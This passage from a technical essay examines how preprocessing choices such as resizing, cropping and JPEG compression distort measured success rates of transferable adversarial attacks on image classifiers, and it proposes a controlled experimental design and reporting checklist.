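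The comparison with other attacks is less reliable. Zou and colleagues report that CAA beat the best rival on defended networks by 13.5 points, but they measured CAA's success after preprocessing and that of ordinary attacks without it. CAA also started from 448-pixel images, while its rivals started from 224-pixel ones. The default JPEG quality was 50, which can cause errors even on clean images, and any such errors would count as successes only for CAA. Compressing the rivals' images might have weakened those attacks or added errors that counted as successes for them too, so the size of CAA's lead under equal conditions is unknown.

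## How benchmarks handle preprocessing and how to isolate its effect

The comparison between CAA and its rivals mixed images tested before preprocessing with images tested after it. This can easily happen because transfer papers follow no common rule about what input the victim model should receive. Li and colleagues found two conventions in earlier papers when they built their benchmark, TA-Bench, and adopted a third.

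| Convention | What the victim does with the adversarial image | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feeding | classifies it at whatever size it has | several papers, including those that introduced the attacks Admix and VT |
| Resize only | brings the whole image to its own input size | the papers that introduced the attacks FIA and NAA |
| Full pipeline | resizes and crops as its official implementation does | Li and colleagues |

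A 224-pixel image is already the right size for a ResNet-50 victim, so feeding it directly and only resizing it are equivalent. The full pipeline enlarges it to 256 pixels and then crops it. If the victim normally takes 299-pixel images, all three conventions can give different results.

Feeding images to each model without resizing them comes closest to a matched test, but many vision transformers accept only one input size. If an experimenter resizes images only for the models that require it, the results table mixes two preprocessing conventions.

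### What the 1.6-point gap contains

In TA-Bench's only direct comparison, described earlier, using the victims' own preprocessing lowered the success rate of iterative FGSM on ResNet-50 from about 13.8% to 12.2%.

Part of that gap may come from mistakes the victims would also make on clean photographs. Li and colleagues say the victims classified all 5,000 clean photographs correctly, but they don't say which pipeline was used, and they report no clean accuracy without the official pipeline. The official pipeline seems likelier, since they use it for the rest of the benchmark.

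If skipping the pipeline made the victims misclassify about 1.9% of the clean photographs, those errors could explain the whole gap. They would add about 1.6 points, because the attack would have fooled roughly one in eight of those photographs anyway. That is not a large error rate. In *SysNoise*, replacing the resizer alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.75 points on average, and an unfamiliar input size could lower it more. But photographs that ten different models all classify correctly are easy, which should keep the errors down. Clean errors therefore probably account for some of the 1.6 points, but only the missing clean test could show how much. If the victims had instead passed the check without their pipelines, the true loss would be larger than 1.6 points.

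Chance is a less likely explanation because the average covers 5,000 images and nine victims. Small differences in settings could still matter a little. In the L2-constrained version of the benchmark, the average accuracy for iterative FGSM on ResNet-50 is 88.21% in one table and 87.93% in another.

Rounding should play almost no part, because the attack takes 100 steps of exactly one grey level.

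### Why the average is so much smaller than the one-pixel result

In the test by Xie and colleagues, enlarging an image by one pixel lowered the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate on its own surrogate by 95 points, from 97.4%. In TA-Bench, using the official preprocessing pipelines lowered iterative FGSM's success rate by less than 2 points. The difference is partly because iterative FGSM started much lower. It fooled other networks on only 13.8% of images, so its success rate could not have fallen by more than 13.8 points.

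Carlini-Wagner still lost a much larger share of its successes than iterative FGSM, about 98% compared with 12%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the margin by which images cross the decision boundary, which a minimal-norm attack keeps very small. A fixed-budget perturbation that happens to fool another network may cross that network's boundary by a little or a lot. The resize also pushes some failed images over the boundary, which offsets part of the loss. FGSM with a budget of 10 lost less than a quarter of its successes in the same one-pixel test.

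The average may also hide large differences between victims. It would be the same whether all nine victims lost 1.6 points each or one lost almost 15 points and the others lost nothing.

The 1.6-point loss may not be typical of a pipeline. Li and colleagues report that other attacks and surrogates behave similarly, but give no figures for them. Their strongest combination of input changes and momentum, which includes input diversity, fools the victims on 64.3% of images through the full pipeline. If it also lost an eighth of its successes, the loss would be about 9 points. The loss could be much smaller, because input diversity may help the perturbation remain effective after resizing.

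### What TransferAttack and other benchmarks specify

TransferAttack, the code library behind the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers more than a hundred attacks. The table compares the settings that the two papers describe.

| Setting | TA-Bench | TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 5,000 that all the victims classify correctly | 1,000, with no stated check of the victims |
| Size of the attacked image | the surrogate's default size, preferably without cropping | 224 pixels, reduced from 299 |
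| Victim's resize and crop | official implementation | not stated |
| Victim's normalization | official implementation | not stated |
| Budget and steps, in grey levels | 8, in 100 steps of 1 | 16, in 10 steps of 1.6 |
| File format and rounding | not stated | advises saving as PNG or JPG before testing |
| Score | victim's accuracy | share of images that the victim gets wrong |

Wang and colleagues advise saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files because they found that several studies had tested floating-point images that no one could submit to a real system. JPEG compression lowered the success rates of targeted attacks on vision-language models by between 5 and 20 points on average, so two laboratories could both follow this advice and still publish quite different rates.

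Wang and colleagues also recommend PyTorch's updated weights for the ResNet family, selected with the setting "DEFAULT". PyTorch's official preprocessing for the newer ResNet-50 weights resizes images to 232 pixels. A laboratory that switches to these weights and follows the official preprocessing therefore changes both the network and the pipeline. The setting "DEFAULT" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to different weights in different versions of the library.

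Without a check on clean images, the benchmark's averages include ordinary classification errors. Iterative FGSM averages 27.7% over 13 models. Of this, 3.1 points come from the adversarially trained network, whose score is probably mostly such errors. Another 2.0 come from a network defended by averaging predictions over noisy copies of the image, and its scores also barely differ between weak attacks. A further 7.7 come from ResNet-50, the surrogate itself.

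TA-Bench avoids most of this for its main victims. Li and colleagues report accuracy instead of a success rate because that makes it easier to add victims later, but any clean image that a new victim misclassifies will look like a successful attack.

Other recent benchmarks focus on different problems. TransferBench, a 2025 framework for attacks that combine several surrogates, defines 16 scenarios to standardize surrogate choice, query count and victim robustness, but not preprocessing. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision, whose preprocessing can't be matched because its pipeline is hidden.

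Attack libraries can make some mistakes less likely. When a user loads a model, torchattack attaches that model's own image transform and normalization as two separate functions, so the user doesn't have to copy constants by hand. The experimenter still has to decide whether to give the victim a finished adversarial image without applying the victim's transform (direct feeding) or to apply the transform first (the full pipeline).

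### Whether attacks change rank

Neither TA-Bench nor TransferAttack ranks the same attacks under all three conventions. Large gaps should survive a change of convention. In TA-Bench, iterative FGSM on ResNet-50 succeeds 12.2% of the time and the strongest combination 64.3%, and no plausible resizer would reverse that order. But three momentum attacks on ResNet-50 leave the victims with average accuracies of 82.42%, 82.46% and 82.91%, so a pipeline that weakened one of them by half a point more than the others could change their order.

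Wang and colleagues' results contain much larger reversals between an ordinary victim and one that processes its input heavily. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. The table gives success rates in percent for four attacks on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Swin | Inception-v3 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 28.1 | 37.4 | 13.3 |
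| The same with a smoothed gradient (translation-invariant) | 19.0 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 53.5 | 57.3 | 22.9 |
| Patch-wise attack | 20.6 | 57.9 | 38.3 |

Smoothing the gradient lowers the momentum attack's success rate by 9 points on Swin, a vision transformer, but raises it by 19 points on DiffPure. The patch-wise attack, which spreads part of the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, scores 33 points below variance tuning on Swin and 15 points above it on DiffPure. Gradient smoothing also spreads changes over neighbouring pixels, so both attacks should produce coarser patterns that survive DiffPure's cleaning.

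These reversals do not prove that preprocessing is responsible, because the victims differ in more than their input processing. The smoothed attack also does slightly better than the plain one on the adversarially trained network, which has no cleaning step, and slightly worse on another defence that cleans its input. Running the same Swin network with and without DiffPure's cleaning step would show whether preprocessing causes the reversals. The clearest case with fixed weights remains the test by Aydemir and colleagues, in which JPEG compression made single-step FGSM outperform the iterative version on Inception-v3.

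Attacks with the same name may produce different patterns. Li and colleagues implement the translation-invariant attack by randomly shifting the image up to 3 pixels, because they found this more effective than the usual blurring of the gradient. TransferAttack describes the blurred version. Resizing may affect the two versions to different degrees, so if the benchmarks' results for this attack differ, the difference could come from the implementation as well as from the victims' pipelines.

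### A design that separates the pipeline from the network

The experiment centers on four tests of the same set of finished adversarial images, one for each combination of two sets of weights and two pipelines. Each network always applies its own normalization.

| Weights | Surrogate's pipeline | Victim's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | whether the attack works at all | how much the pipeline alone undoes |
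| Victim | transfer between networks | the usual benchmark result |

Each row shows the pipeline loss for one network, and each column compares the two networks on identical pixels. Most papers report only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ in both network and pipeline.

A surrogate with a fixed input size cannot always accept the output of the victim's pipeline. When it can't, the experimenter can test the steps that preserve the size, such as enlarging a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and cropping it back to 224, and separately report the effect of changing the input size for networks that allow it.

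All four tests should start from saved files. The program writes each adversarial image as a PNG, reads it back and checks the largest pixel change against the budget. This catches truncation and most unit errors. Comparing the saved file with the original floating-point array on the same network measures the loss from rounding. If the real system receives JPEG files, compression at a stated quality is a separate test.

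Clean images need to go through every pipeline as well. The simplest filter keeps only photographs that both networks classify correctly under both pipelines. This selects for photographs that are easy to classify, which may be harder to attack, so the paper should also report the number removed and the unfiltered rates.

A random-noise control measures how often a perturbation of the same size changes the label without using the gradient. Randomly raising or lowering every value by the full budget produces noise with the same largest change and L2 norm as an FGSM perturbation. The experimenter should draw the noise once per image. Mao and colleagues instead selected noise that fooled the surrogate, so their noise is a weak attack and unsuitable as a control.

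A resizer weakens random noise more than it weakens a coarse perturbation, so the two can be equal in size in the file but not at the network's input. Adding the perturbation made for a different photograph is a useful second control because it keeps the mixture of fine and coarse patterns. This control is strict because some perturbations fool a network on many images.

Finally, the experimenter should compare the same images before and after the change of pipeline. If b images stop fooling the network and c images begin to, out of n, then

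pipeline loss = (b − c)/n

standard error ≈ √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The standard error estimates how much the result would typically vary between samples of photographs. Counting b and c separately also shows whether a small loss reflects few changes or many that cancelled out.

### An invented example in which two attacks swap rank

The following figures are invented. Attacks A and B use the same 224-pixel surrogate and the same budget, but A produces a fine pattern and B a coarser one. The victim is a convolutional network whose official pipeline enlarges images to 342 pixels and crops them to the central 299. The experimenter uses 1,000 photographs whose clean versions both networks classify correctly in every test, and evaluates the attacks on saved PNG files. Results are percentages of images misclassified.

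| Test | Attack A | Attack B | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, direct feeding | 99 | 97 | 1 |
| Surrogate, victim's pipeline | 90 | 96 | 1 |
| Victim, direct feeding | 48 | 42 | 2 |
| Victim, resize only | 38 | 39 | 1 |
| Victim, full pipeline | 30 | 37 | 1 |

A paper that feeds the images directly would report that attack A transfers better than attack B by 6 points. With resizing alone the two are nearly tied, and with the full pipeline B does better by 7 points. B is therefore the better attack on the deployed system, although A is better for showing that the two networks share weaknesses.

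The pipeline loss on the victim is 18 points for A and 5 for B. If A's loss consists of 210 images that stop working and 30 that start working, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance could not plausibly produce a loss this large. The noise column shows that an arbitrary disturbance explains at most 2 points of any rate.

If the experimenter had checked the clean photographs only with the full pipeline, the test set might include another 80 photographs that the victim gets wrong when it receives them directly at 224 pixels. If the victim still gets them all wrong after the attack, A's success rate under direct feeding rises from 48% to about 52%. If A fools the same 30% of the larger set through the full pipeline, its apparent pipeline loss grows from 18 to 22 points, although the attack has not changed. This error may affect the TA-Bench comparison.

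### Why the losses need not add up

The fall in an attack's success rate from surrogate to victim can be divided between the networks and the pipeline, but the division depends on which is changed first. In the example, attack A falls from 99% to 30%. If the weights change first, the networks account for 51 points and the pipeline for 18. If the pipeline changes first, it accounts for only 9 points and the networks for 60. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the same pipeline change lowers the success rate more on the victim, where the attack's margin is smaller.

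The measured effect of a preprocessing step can depend on which steps are already in the pipeline. Suppose 100 images fool a victim model, 30 with a margin of 1, 50 with a margin of 3 and 20 with a margin of 5, in arbitrary units. If resizing and JPEG compression each remove 2 units of margin, either step alone stops 30 images. Together they remove 4 units and stop 80 images, more than the 60 expected from adding their separate effects. Whichever step the experimenter adds first appears to lower the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points, and the other by 50.

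The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If 30 images had a margin of 1 and the other 70 a margin of 5, each step alone would stop 30 images, and both together would stop the same 30. Real steps also change each other's effect. For example, if a resizer smooths away the fine part of a perturbation, JPEG has less to remove.

For this reason, an experiment should measure each step twice, once by adding it alone to the matched test and once by leaving it out of the full pipeline. In the example with 80 failures, adding JPEG alone lowers measured transfer by 30 points, and leaving it out of the full pipeline raises it by 50. Together, these figures describe JPEG's effect better than any single share of the total.

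### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following details to judge how much of a transfer rate comes from the pipeline:

- the size of the image the attacker submits, and whether the attack came before or after the surrogate's resize and crop
- the exact weights of each network, with the library and version that supplied them
- each network's resize, crop, interpolation rule, anti-aliasing and normalization, including the order of the colour channels
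- the budget and step size in grey levels, and the largest change and average L2 norm measured in the saved files
- the file format and whether the program rounds or truncates, plus the quality and chroma subsampling for JPEG
- each network's clean accuracy under every pipeline, and the rule for excluding photographs
- success rates for the surrogate and the victim under both pipelines, with the noise control beside them
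- the numbers of images that each change of pipeline stops and starts, for each victim separately

Most of this fits in one table and a short appendix. Publishing the saved adversarial images would help even more, because other researchers could run the same files through a pipeline the original experiment left out.
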